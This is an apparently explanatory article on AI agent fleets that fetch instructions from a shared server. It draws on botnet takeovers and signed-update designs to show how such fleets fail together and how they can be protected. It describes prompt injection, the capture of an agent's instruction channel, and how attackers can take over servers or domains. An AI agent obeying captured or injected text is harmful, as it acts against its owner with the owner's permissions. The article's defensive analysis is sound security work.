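# Agent Fleets That Fetch Instructions from One Server: Shared Failure and Compromised Updates

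## How agents fetch instructions on a schedule, and why their failures coincide

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell (a computer's command line), a browser or an email account. Many agents also work without a person prompting them. A timer wakes them every half-hour or every few hours, and they look for something to do. Some of them poll a server, which means they check it at set intervals for anything new. When they find new instructions, they read and follow them.

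A fleet is a set of agents or machines that take updates from the same source, whoever owns them. Ten thousand strangers who each run one agent at home have a fleet between them if all the agents read the same file. One edit to that file can repair every agent that checks in or, if the edit is bad or malicious, redirect them all. The server is therefore a single point of failure, meaning a component whose fault or capture affects everything that depends on it. It is also one part of the instruction channel, the path by which new instructions reach a fleet. The channel runs from the author through the server, its domain name and the network to the agent's own fetching routine, and trouble anywhere along it can have much the same effect on the agents.

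### One polling cycle

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025, is a useful example because its developers document the routine closely. An OpenClaw agent runs on its user's own device or in the cloud and takes messages through apps such as WhatsApp. It can reach much of the host machine, including the files, command line and browser, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026). In each scheduled run, called a heartbeat, the agent starts without a user's request and works through a list of standing tasks.

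A timer starts each run. The default interval in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* guide is 30 minutes, or an hour with certain Anthropic logins, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives the same figures. Before calling the model, which costs money, the software checks whether the run should go ahead. It skips the run outside the owner's chosen hours or when the checklist file is empty, and postpones it while other scheduled work is under way.

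If the run goes ahead, the software sends the model a standing prompt to read the checklist and follow it strictly. The checklist is a file on the owner's machine, so nothing has come from outside yet. The fetch happens when the agent follows a line in that file to download a remote text and follow that too. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes a line of this kind in the sign-up instructions of a social network for agents.

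The downloaded text then enters the model's context, which is all the input the model uses to produce its next step, including the developer's prompt, the conversation so far, and any files it has opened. Developers train models to give some of these inputs more weight than others, but they all arrive as text. A heartbeat prompt carries a good deal of weight because OpenClaw delivers it as a message from the user. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, also delivers its recurring instruction as a normal user turn, according to the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* guide. Authority passes from the owner's prompt to the checklist and then to the remote file, which the owner may never have read.

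The agent then acts with its owner's permissions. If the owner has let it send email, it can send email in the owner's name. Whoever wrote the remote text needs no password to the owner's machine, because the agent is already logged in. If the agent finds nothing that needs attention, it replies with an agreed code word, and the software drops the reply so that the owner doesn't receive a stream of empty messages. The session transcript can still record the run. The timer then restarts for the next run.

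OpenClaw's developers have since retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* guide, scheduled checks are now ordinary automation jobs, a new installation gets one "Proactive check" every 30 minutes, and the software no longer reads the old checklist file. The standing tasks are now stored elsewhere, but the agent still runs them on a schedule.

### Code, settings, written instructions and weights

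An agent's behaviour can change when somebody updates its code, settings, written instructions or model weights. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these updates are delivered in very different ways.

Code is the program itself. Anthropic's updates to Claude Code download and install in the background and take effect the next time the user starts the program. Settings are structured options, such as a list of commands the agent may not run. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* describes how a company's administrators can set these centrally. Claude Code fetches the settings at startup, checks for changes every hour, and applies the same settings to everyone in the organisation. It discards any entry that does not match a fixed format. If a setting would run shell commands, a user in an interactive session has to approve it first.

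Written instructions often come as skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. In the design that Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced, the model starts with only the name and description of each installed skill and reads the full text when it judges the skill relevant to the task. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the program checks for changes to skills tied to a user's online account about every 10 minutes while the session is in use and about every 40 minutes while it is idle. An edited skill then replaces the old one in the running session, without a restart. Some plugins bundle skills with hooks, which are commands that the program runs automatically at fixed moments, but a change to those hooks needs a reload.

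Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. When a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can replace its weights without changing anything on the user's machine. Every agent that calls the model may then behave differently, starting with its next request.

Written instructions need no installation step because the model runs them directly. Conventional code has to be in the right form and place before a processor can execute it, which is why installing it involves unpacking and restarting. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, calls a skill "inert text until a model reads it". *Skillware* (2026) adds that such text has neither the grammar nor the determinism of a programming language. No compiler will therefore reject a faulty sentence, and a wrong paragraph in good English reads like any other, whereas a garbled program usually crashes. The usual safeguards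 on installation, such as an administrator's password or a signature check, are also missing unless somebody builds them in.

Later edits to a skill do not reach an owner who copied it once and never refreshed it. Agents that do receive an edit may not follow it, because written instructions control an agent less reliably than code does. Destefanis describes skill text as advisory, since the model may read it, put it off or skip it, while a hook runs every time.

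### Silence, mistakes and capture

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, groups together an outage, a misconfiguration and a successful attack at one provider as events that could degrade a large share of deployed agents at once. That grouping is reasonable for an insurer counting claims, but a fleet's designer needs to treat the three separately because the agents receive different things in each case. In an outage they receive no instructions, after a misconfiguration they receive incorrect instructions from the legitimate author, and after a successful attack they receive instructions from someone else.

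When the server stops responding, what happens next depends on how the software was designed. Claude Code keeps downloaded skills on disk and goes on loading them when it cannot reach the server. It treats central settings the same way by default, but an organisation can have the program refuse to start without a fresh copy. Saved copies keep the fleet working, but any error in them stays in force because the correction cannot arrive. If the program requires a fresh copy, one server's outage stops everyone who tries to start it. A machine that has never fetched the central settings starts without them by default, so during an outage it runs without the restrictions they contain.

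An instruction file can become wrong simply because nobody updates it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a project file with the line "Use print() for progress messages". The line is phrased as a command, but it describes the code as it was when someone wrote it, and it stays in the file after the code changes. Claude Code places the file near the start of the conversation with a notice that its contents override default behaviour, while the model sees the actual code only later, when the agent opens it. A stale local file misleads the agents on one project, but a stale line in a file that a whole fleet polls would mislead every agent in the fleet in the same way.

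Capture means someone other than the intended author controls the text, for example by stealing the password or buying the domain name after it lapsed. The effect is the same if the legitimate owner changes their intentions. In each case, the text still arrives on time, from the right address and in the right format.

Capturing the channel is a different problem from prompt injection, though the two overlap. In prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats text in material it reads as an instruction to obey. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that a user has asked to summarise a web page, where hidden text directs it to disclose information instead. An agent on a captured channel correctly treats the file as instructions, because its owner did ask it to obey the file. Training a model to tell data from instructions will therefore not be enough. Either the model has to judge whether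 its owner would want this particular instruction, or something outside the model has to check who wrote it.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a mathematical study, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat a bad update as a common shock, an event that hits the whole fleet at a time nobody chose. A deliberate attack differs from such an accident because the attacker chooses the time, and also has more reason to target a larger fleet if the gain grows with the number of agents while breaking in takes the same effort.

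### An invented example with 10,000 agents

Suppose that 10,000 agents poll one server, that their check-in times are evenly spread, and that the server holds a bad text for exactly 30 minutes before someone corrects it. All the numbers here are invented. If N is the number of agents, W the length of the bad period and T the polling interval, the number of agents that read the bad text is

N × W / T, or N if W is longer than T.

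An eighth of the fleet, or 1,250 agents, checks in during the bad half-hour if the interval is four hours, and all 10,000 do if it is 30 minutes.

The long interval delays the repair, even though it looks safer. An agent that read the bad text keeps it until its next check-in, which on a four-hour schedule comes three and a half to four hours after the correction. The table assumes that each agent keeps following whatever it last read.

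| Polling interval | Agents that read the bad text | Time each one follows it | Total time under the bad text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1,250 | 4 hours | 5,000 agent-hours |
| 1 hour | 5,000 | 1 hour | 5,000 agent-hours |
| 30 minutes | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 5,000 agent-hours |
| 10 minutes | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 5,000 agent-hours |

The last column is 5,000 agent-hours at every interval, because changing the interval only spreads those hours over more or fewer agents. If the bad text makes agents slow or wasteful, the damage builds up over time, and the interval hardly affects the total. If the text causes one irreversible act as soon as an agent reads it, such as a payment or a deleted archive, the harm depends on how many agents read it. The four-hour fleet then has one-eighth as many readers as the 30-minute fleet. A repair stops further harm but cannot undo a sent email. Nagaraj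 and Lee prove that for irreversible harm, neither detection nor reversal can substitute for prevention, assuming no review can catch the act before it happens.

A long interval also allows more time to respond because agents pick up the bad text more slowly, at about 42 a minute on the four-hour schedule against 333 a minute on the 30-minute one. The effect is like a crude staged rollout, in which a small share of a fleet receives an update before the rest, except that nobody chose that share and perhaps nobody is monitoring it.

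All of this assumes that check-ins are evenly spread, but people like round numbers, and many schedules fire on the hour. To protect servers from sudden load, OpenClaw shifts recurring on-the-hour jobs by up to five minutes unless the owner asks for exact timing, according to its *Automation schedules* guide. GitHub's *Schedule Syntax* describes how its agent workflows can scatter daily runs across the day, each at its own fixed time.

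Spreading check-ins over only five minutes does little to keep agents from failing together. If 10,000 agents all check in during the first five minutes of every hour, and the server sends out bad text for a half-hour that starts at a random moment, an average of 5,000 agents read it, as in the table. But the actual number is almost never 5,000. In 25 cases out of 60 all 10,000 agents read the bad text, in another 25 none do, and in the remaining 10 only some do. An attacker would choose a starting time that catches all of them.

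### The same average with a hundred times the spread

Correlated failures are failures that occur together because they share a cause. If each of the 10,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, the expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a day, whatever the causes are.

In a fleet of 10,000 agents that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, an average of ten fail per day. If the causes are independent, such as a full disk on one machine and an expired password on another, the standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically stray from the average) is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. On roughly 96 days in 100, between 4 and 16 agents fail. If there is one shared cause, such as a bad text that makes every agent fail together, the number of failures is either 0 or 10,000, and the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999),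 or about 316. Each owner faces the same risk in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone who must deal with the whole fleet, because a help desk that can handle ten broken agents a day cannot handle 10,000 in an afternoon.

Shared causes also make unreliability hard to detect. When agents fail independently, an operator sees about ten failures a day and quickly learns what goes wrong. With a shared cause, the operator has a 69% chance of seeing no failures for an entire year, assuming each day's outcome is independent of the others, so a year without failures is weak evidence that the fleet is safe.

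Real fleets fall between these extremes, though not comfortably. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures and p the chance that one agent fails, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32. Adding agents does not solve this, because only independent failures average out as a fleet grows. If all failures were independent, the share of agents failing would settle near 0.1%. With correlated failures, Nagaraj and Lee derive a lower bound on the fleet's worst-case losses that holds however large the fleet becomes. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it shows how correlation affects losses but does not establish how large those losses would be in practice.

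*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, with the results scored by fixed rules. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. Some overlap is expected in a handoff, since the receiving agent has to work with what it gets. But the link between their failures was significantly weaker when the two agents ran on different models, which suggests that sharing a model is part of the cause. Using models from different companies did not weaken the link significantly further.

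That experiment varied the model but not the instructions, and a fleet that polls one server may well share both. It also used test missions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists correlated failures among the risks of systems with many agents, and describes the evidence from systems in actual use as limited.

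## From 2000: botnets and the servers that commanded them

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely. Many botnets were large fleets whose infected machines, called bots, polled a command-and-control server for orders. Their operators used them to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic, and the machines' owners rarely knew.

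At first, most operators gave orders over Internet Relay Chat, a text chat system. Each bot joined a channel, and a single command typed there reached every bot logged in. This was the usual design until January 2007, when the Storm botnet departed from it, as van Ruitenbeek and Sanders note in *Modeling Peer-to-Peer Botnets* (2008). Other operators moved to ordinary web servers, and each bot checked the server for new orders at set intervals.

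Polling let operators control machines they could not connect to directly. Most home and office computers are behind a router or firewall that allows outgoing connections but blocks incoming ones, so the machine has to contact the operator. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues reported in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* that 78.9% of the machines in one 2009 botnet were behind such equipment. Having every machine poll one server required few resources and gave the operator a count of the fleet, a place to collect stolen data and a way to replace the software on every machine within one polling interval.

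Relying on one command server also gave defenders a single target. Police can seize the physical server. A registrar, a company that sells domain names, can point the server's name at a different machine. If the bots are going to look up a name that the operator hasn't bought yet, somebody else can buy it first. Security researchers call the machine that then receives the bots' traffic a sinkhole.

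Srizbi was one of the largest spam botnets of 2008. After authorities took down its control servers at a facility called McColo, the security firm FireEye worked with Microsoft and others to register the domain names that Srizbi's bots would try next. This kept the botnet's operators from regaining control for about two weeks, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. FireEye could not afford to keep buying names, and the operators regained control.

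### Ten days in control of Torpig

In January 2009 Stone-Gross and his colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over Torpig, a botnet that stole bank logins and card numbers. Its bots contacted their server every 20 minutes. Torpig's operators had seen that one fixed domain name is "a single point of failure", so each bot used the date to generate a new list of names and tried them in order until a server gave a valid reply. But every bot generated the same list, and anyone who had studied the software could generate it too. The operators had not bought the names for the coming weeks, so the researchers bought some of them and set up a server whose replies the bots accepted as genuine.

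The researchers had registered enough domain names for three weeks but kept control for only ten days. Torpig had reached its victims through another piece of malware, Mebroot, which polled a separate server every two hours and could replace Torpig. The researchers had not captured that server, and on 4 February the operators used it to send out a new version of Torpig with a different list of names. The bots had two instruction channels, and whoever held the one that could replace the software ultimately controlled them.

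During the ten days, 1,247,642 internet addresses contacted the researchers' server, but Stone-Gross and colleagues put the number of infected machines at 182,800. Many internet providers give a customer a new address every time the connection restarts, and one machine used 694 addresses in that period. Counting addresses can also miss infected machines, because all the computers in an office may share one address. For Torpig, changing addresses had a much larger effect than shared ones, and they also distorted comparisons between countries. Germany had fewer than half as many infected machines as the United States but about twice as many addresses.

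To count machines rather than addresses, the researchers used an identifier that each bot computed, normally from the details of its hard disk, and sent with every report. They found 180,835 different identifiers. But in 2,079 cases, reports with the same identifier gave different values for things that should not change, such as the operating system, so some machines evidently shared an identifier. Counting distinct combinations of identifier, system version, language settings and Torpig version raised the total to 182,914. The researchers then subtracted 114 machines that looked like other people's experiments.

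The corrected figure is still a total over ten days. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues reported in *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (2011) that on average only about 49,000 machines were online at once. Within a single hour, the counts of addresses and machines differed by only 1.3%, since few addresses change that quickly. Anyone estimating a fleet's size from a server's log therefore needs to know what period the log covers and whether it identifies machines or only addresses.

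The researchers could have sent the bots new settings, including a blank file that might have stopped attacks on particular banks. They sent only acknowledgements, and did not send a command to uninstall Torpig, because they could not predict how a change would affect an important machine, such as a hospital server. They passed what they had learned to banks and law enforcement, which helped to secure stolen accounts. The botnet survived "virtually unscathed", and about 50,000 infected machines were online at once in November 2009.

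### Conficker's daily list of names

Conficker, a worm that began spreading through unpatched Windows computers in November 2008, also computed its domain names from the date. Its first version produced 250 names a day and tried them every three hours. The worm's author needed to register only one or a few of them to reach the fleet.

Unlike Torpig, Conficker accepted a file only if it carried a valid digital signature, which shows which key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. Presumably only Conficker's author had the private key, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), an account from ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names. Defenders who bought a domain name could count the bots and keep the author out, but without the key they could not give the bots orders.

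So they tried to keep the author from getting any of the names. At first one small company, Support Intelligence, was registering about 500 a day, largely at its own expense. In February 2009 the registries, which run endings such as .com and .org, agreed to block the names. Researchers computed each day's list in advance and sent it to them. The informal alliance that ran this effort became the Conficker Working Group.

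The author responded within weeks with a new version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 endings, many of them run by individual countries. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that buying that many names would have cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year. Blocking them cost less but required registries around the world to cooperate, and some refused to act without a court order. Piscitello points out that when the list changes every day, even one day spent on a court order can delay the response.

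Each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If it chose them at random, 1% of the bots would have tried any single name that the defenders missed that day, or 10,000 machines in a fleet of a million. The new version could also pass signed files directly from one infected machine to another, so reaching a small number of machines might have been enough to spread an update.

Nearly a million machines received the new version despite the blocking, according to the Rendon Group. In April 2009 the author used some of them to install a program that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software. The members of the Working Group considered it their main success that the author never gained control of the whole botnet. That judgement comes from interviews with 15 of the members, and nobody knows what the author would otherwise have done. They were just as clear that their main failure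 was that the infected machines stayed infected. Piscitello cites an estimate of about seven million in October 2009. Blocking a domain name stops new instructions but leaves the software in place, and the signature check prevented the defenders from using the names they held to send a repair.

### Botnets without a central server

An operator can also run a botnet without a central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet such as Storm, each bot keeps a list of other bots and exchanges commands with them, so there is no single machine or domain name to seize. By 2012 the design was common enough for Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), to study eleven active peer-to-peer botnets from four families and try small-scale attacks on them.

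Without a central server, the bots were hard to count. The researchers first went from bot to bot collecting lists of neighbours. They also placed their own machines in seven of the botnets and waited for bots to contact them. In the larger of two botnets in the Sality family, the first method found 22,351 addresses in a day and the second found 912,090. Most of the bots were behind routers and firewalls, so the researchers could not contact them directly, and other Sality bots did not list them as neighbours. Because most of these botnets did not share identifiers, the researchers had to count addresses, so the larger number is open to the overcounting that the Torpig study found.

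Some botnets were much harder to take over than others. The Kelihos family was fairly easy to redirect, and researchers had captured two versions of it, in September 2011 and March 2012, but a third then appeared. ZeroAccess appeared vulnerable to a sustained takeover attempt. Sality was much harder, because its bots rated their neighbours on past behaviour and would not readily drop one with a good record. Zeus bots blocked addresses that contacted them too often. A Zeus bot that went seven days without an update could also fall back on a weekly list of 1,000 domain names, so a lasting takeover would have needed help from the domain registries as well.

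All the active botnets in the study signed their commands, which kept outsiders from issuing new ones. But every botnet studied could be disrupted in at least one way. Technical strength also didn't explain how long a botnet lasted, since ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived despite its weaknesses. A botnet may survive simply because nobody with enough time and money has attacked it.

Rossow and colleagues also considered cutting the links between bots until no order could spread. They tried this only on single machines and regarded it as a last resort, because afterwards nobody could reach the bots, including anyone who wanted to identify the victims. Removing the central server from an agent fleet has a similar drawback. An attacker can no longer take over the whole fleet through one server, but the operators also lose the fastest way to send out a repair.

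### The police updates of 2021 and 2023

The Torpig researchers had declined to change anything on the victims' machines. Police forces later made such changes, with court approval, through the botnets' own update systems.

Emotet began in 2014 as malware for stealing bank logins and became a service that let other criminals into infected computers. It ran on several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Bots contacted the outer tier of servers, mostly hacked websites, about every 15 minutes. Those servers passed the traffic to inner tiers of machines that the operators rented. In January 2021 police in several countries gained access to the inner tiers.

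There they replaced an Emotet file with one of their own, which the bots then downloaded as a routine update. FBI agent Newman (2021) described its effect to a US court in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with police servers, which recorded the addresses of the machines that connected and passed nothing on. This cut the machines off from the criminals but left Emotet installed. A module that police had delivered in January removed it on 25 April, according to *Emotet malware forcibly removed today by German police update*, by the blogger who writes as Dissent (2021).

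The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* states that investigators had found about 1.6 million addresses of apparently infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. By 19 February, after more than three weeks, only about 2,000 US computers had received the police file. Given the 15-minute interval, a machine that was switched on and still infected should have collected it within hours. An update sent through a polling channel reaches only machines that still poll, and many of the 45,000 were probably switched off, already clean or counted under more than one address.

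The FBI went further with Qakbot in August 2023. Its agents gained access to the panel criminals used to run the botnet, redirected the traffic through FBI servers and told the bots to download a program that uninstalled Qakbot. Officials told The Record, a news site, that this was in effect sending out an "update". The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that investigators identified over 700,000 computers as apparently infected, but Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about computer crime, reported removals from "tens of thousands" of machines on the day of the announcement.

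### Objections to cleaning other people's computers

The owners had not agreed to this, and most did not know their computers were infected. American investigators relied on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which allows one judge to issue a single warrant for remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The Emotet warrant ran for 14 days and followed three earlier ones. It let officers copy routing information and the malware's keys and server lists, and barred them from taking other content.

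A search warrant is an odd fit for an update, because the law provides for searching computers and copying information from them, whereas the Emotet file was meant to change what the malware did. The FBI maintained that the file changed only what the criminals had installed. Jurisdiction was also unclear, since foreign officers had put the file on a server abroad and computers all over the world were downloading it. Newman told the court that he sought the warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a judge regarded the operation as joint. An American warrant does not settle whether the same download was lawful in the other countries it reached. Stone-Gross and colleagues had run into this problem with Torpig, whose operators, victims and investigators could all be under different laws.

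Side effects are the more practical worry. Police could test their file in advance, but not on every computer that would receive it, and the owners had no chance to refuse or to make a backup first. Both clean-ups also left in place any other malware, such as ransomware, that had already arrived through the botnet. An owner who heard that the FBI had cleaned the machine might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

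Leaving a botnet running also harmed people. A US prosecutor quoted by Krebs on Security said Qakbot had played a part in 40 ransomware attacks over 18 months, which cost the victims more than $58 million. Rossow and colleagues report the argument that contacting infected machines does no additional harm, since other bots contact them all the time. That is a fair defence of redirecting traffic, but a weaker one of running an uninstaller, which changes the machine. The better argument for the police operations is that they were narrow and had a judge's approval, while the alternative was to leave the machines open to people who sold access to them. University researchers had no comparable authority. Stone-Gross and colleagues wanted an outside body to review such experiments, though they doubted that ordinary ethics boards had the technical knowledge.

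### How far the comparison with agents holds

An agent fleet that polls one server has the same layout as a centralised botnet, and outsiders can take over its channel in much the same ways. The two are less alike in what happens after the instructions arrive.

A bot executes fixed commands. Torpig's server could acknowledge a report or send a settings file with set fields, and a working bot applied any valid settings it received. An agent's model interprets text, which controls it less reliably, and agents running on different models may respond differently to the same sentence. The number of agents that fetch a bad file is therefore only an upper limit on the number that carry it out, whereas for bots the two numbers are close. But a sentence may be enough to get an agent to attempt a task that nobody has written code for, while a botnet operator has to supply a program for anything new.

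Unlike the owner of a computer in a botnet, an agent's owner has usually installed the agent and allowed it to follow the file. If the file has a problem, its legitimate author can correct it without a warrant and tell the owners openly. The owners' consent is limited, though, because someone who approved the text at installation has not read the version that arrives a month later.

Removing a standing instruction from an agent is also harder to justify than removing Qakbot, because the agent's owner may depend on the instruction, while hardly anyone would object to losing Qakbot. Someone who took over a channel to repair the agents on it would face a harder version of the Torpig researchers' dilemma. An uninstaller does much the same thing on every machine, but the effect of a corrective text depends on the model that reads it and on what else the owner has told the agent to do.

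## 2008 to 2021: signed updates, and attacks that signatures did not stop

Legitimate software companies also run fleets, because their programs poll a server for updates and install what they find. In the 2000s, people commonly believed an update was safe if it came over an encrypted connection or carried a valid signature. An encrypted connection lets a machine confirm which server it has reached and stops anyone in between from altering the traffic. A signature lets the machine verify the file itself, whichever server delivered it. Both checks work for these purposes, and signatures had kept defenders from giving orders to Conficker's bots. But a machine can't use either check to find out whether a newer version exists, and each usually depended on a single key.

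### Old versions with valid signatures

*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. Package managers run with full control of the machine. Most download from mirrors, which outside organisations run as copies of the official server. A mirror's administrator does not have the signing key and only copies files that the distribution has already signed. Even so, all ten had weaknesses that a dishonest administrator could exploit.

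Three of the ten checked no signatures, so a mirror's administrator could supply any program. Two others checked the signature on each package but not on the index, which lists the packages and what else each one needs. An attacker could edit the index so that a harmless program appeared to require an old one with a known security hole.

Signing the index as well prevented that, but it left two attacks open. In a replay attack, the attacker supplies an old version in which people have since found a flaw. Its signature is still valid because the file hasn't changed. Most package managers refused to replace an installed program with an older one, so replay worked mainly against people who were installing a program for the first time. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the machine the same list of packages, so repairs released later never appear on it. All ten package managers were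 vulnerable to freeze attacks.

To find out how hard it was to become a mirror, the researchers invented a company called Lockdown Hosting and an administrator for it, and rented a server for $200 a month. All five Linux distributions they applied to accepted the company as an official mirror. Military and government computers were among those that then requested software from it.

Cappos and his colleagues did not attack any of these visitors. From 13 days of requests to one of their mirrors, they estimated that an attacker spending $50 a week could have taken over between 150 and 1,500 machines a week, depending mostly on what the package manager signed. The estimate is rough because they had no list of which old versions an attacker could exploit, so they chose versions at random, and because they left out extra protections that some distributions had. They also could not tell new installations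 from updates in their logs, so the replay figures are upper limits. Their estimate was zero for a package manager that signed its index and also blocked replay and freeze attacks.

Encryption helped when the software's maker ran all the servers itself. SUSE ran its own servers for SUSE Linux Enterprise, and none of the attacks in the study worked against it. Encryption does not protect users from a malicious mirror, because it only secures files in transit. YUM, a widely used package manager, made encrypted connections without checking the server's certificate, so an attacker could impersonate the server.

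Debian and Ubuntu kept a separate official server for security fixes, which stopped a mirror from presenting old versions as current. But if the package manager couldn't reach that server, it skipped it and took whatever the mirrors offered. By February 2009 most major package managers had begun to fix these problems, but *package managers still vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) found that some of the most popular still did not fully protect their users.

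### The four roles of The Update Framework

The attackers in that study had no signing key. In August 2008 intruders broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora, another Linux distribution. The key was stored on that server, protected by a passphrase that staff typed in on the same machine. Fedora issued a new key, but used the old one, which the intruders might have copied, to authenticate it. At about the same time, an intruder at Red Hat got the company's signing system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed that the key was safe in special hardware, but its customers still had no secure way to learn that they should reject those signatures.

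*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes both break-ins and proposes The Update Framework (TUF), a design that assumes an attacker will get at least one key. TUF divides the work of vouching for an update among four roles, each with its own keys. The roles sign files that contain hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does.

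| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong | What an attacker can do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline, rarely used | Anything, including installing malicious software |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the files on offer | Offline | Nothing immediate |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets list | Offline if possible | Nothing immediate |
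| Timestamp | A short-lived notice of the latest snapshot | Online, signing automatically | Withhold updates until another signed file expires |

The last column assumes that the attacker can also answer the machine's requests. An offline key is kept on a device with no network connection, which an intruder cannot reach remotely. The timestamp key has to be online because it signs so often, so the design gives it very little power.

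To release malicious software without the root keys, an attacker needs the keys for all three other roles: targets, snapshot and timestamp. This protection is weaker if a project keeps the snapshot and timestamp keys on the same server for convenience, because an intruder on that server then needs only the targets keys.

The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. In a trial with PyPI, the public collection of Python software, Samuel and colleagues gave each library's developer a role that could approve only that library, so a stolen developer key would endanger one library out of more than 8,000.

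### One check, step by step

Suppose a program polls for updates every four hours and last saw version 4 of the root list and version 840 of the timestamp. Under the specification published by The Update Framework, its next check goes like this:

1. The program records the time and asks for version 5 of the root list. It accepts version 5 only if enough of the keys named in version 4, and enough of those named in version 5, have signed it. It repeats this until there is no newer list, then confirms that the last one hasn't expired.
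2. It downloads the timestamp. The signature must be valid, the version no lower than 840 and the expiry date still ahead. If the version is still 840, nothing is new and the check ends.
3. It downloads the snapshot that the timestamp names and compares the hash. No targets list may have vanished or gone back to an earlier version.
4. It downloads the targets list, which must match the snapshot and carry enough signatures.
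5. It downloads the update itself, compares its size and hash with the list, and only then makes it available for installation.

If a step fails, the program discards what it has just received, reports the problem and tries again later.

An attacker who replays last month's files fails at step 2, because their version number is too low. An attacker who keeps sending version 840 can go undetected until the timestamp expires, because an unchanged number is normal. If timestamps last one day, a program that polls every four hours will detect the problem within 28 hours of the last genuine signature. An attacker can therefore still hide an urgent repair for about a day, and a network operator can prevent the update altogether by blocking the connection, but the program can report that something is wrong.

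Shorter expiry times reduce that delay but make the fleet more dependent on the signing service. If the service is down for longer than a timestamp lasts, every properly working program in the fleet reports a possible attack. Mirrors that copy the official server once a day also need timestamps that last at least a day or two. The specification leaves the response to a failed check up to each application, so two products that use TUF may behave differently in an outage.

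TUF works with any kind of file. Its specification mentions single text files as well as packages and programs, so the same checks would work for a page of instructions to agents.

### How much a second key helps

Under threshold signing, an update is valid only if a set number of separate keys have signed it. Suppose a role has three keys, an update needs signatures from any two, and a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others. The chance of stealing exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance of stealing all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The thief therefore has a 0.725% chance of being able to sign a valid update, compared with 5% if the role used a single key.

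Requiring more signatures makes theft harder, but it also makes the owners more likely to lock themselves out. The table assumes a separate 5% chance that the owners lose each key, for example when a device breaks.

| Rule | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the owners can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

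Samuel and colleagues suggest that even small projects use a signing threshold of at least two of two keys for the root and targets roles. A project that can find a third keyholder could use two of three, which would let it keep signing if one key were lost.

These figures assume that the thefts are independent. If all three keys are on one laptop, a thief who gets into it has all of them, and the chance of failure goes back to 5%. The rule is also much weaker when the keys share only part of their risk. Suppose each key still has a 5% chance of theft, but this includes a 2% chance of one event that exposes all three, such as a break-in at an office backup server. The two-of-three rule then fails about 2.3% of the time, three times as often as with independent keys, and the shared event accounts for nearly all of those failures. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too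 many keys to manage will probably store them together, which makes them no more secure than a single key.

The software that counts the signatures can also have flaws. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23992* (January 2026) describes one in go-tuf, a version of TUF written in the Go programming language. A compromised or badly configured repository could set the required number of signatures to zero, and go-tuf would then accept files without checking any signatures. Its developers have fixed the flaw.

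### Uptane and public logs

A modern car contains dozens of small computers. Some are too weak to carry out TUF's full check, and a faulty combination of updates could affect the brakes. In 2017, researchers and car-industry engineers introduced Uptane, which adapts TUF for cars. The Uptane standard, now at version 2.1.0, lists threats ranging from reading an update in transit to taking control of a vehicle.

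Its main addition is a second repository. The image repository lists all the software that the manufacturer and its suppliers have approved, and its most important keys are kept offline. The director repository specifies which of those images each car should install. It has to respond to each car individually, so its keys are online. A car's main computer installs an image only if both repositories list it. Someone who breaks into the director can choose the wrong approved image for a car but cannot make the main computer accept an unapproved one. The weakest computers in the car may check only the director's signature, which gives them less protection.

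A fleet of agents could use the same division, with one set of keys for approving instructions and a separate server to control which agents receive them and when.

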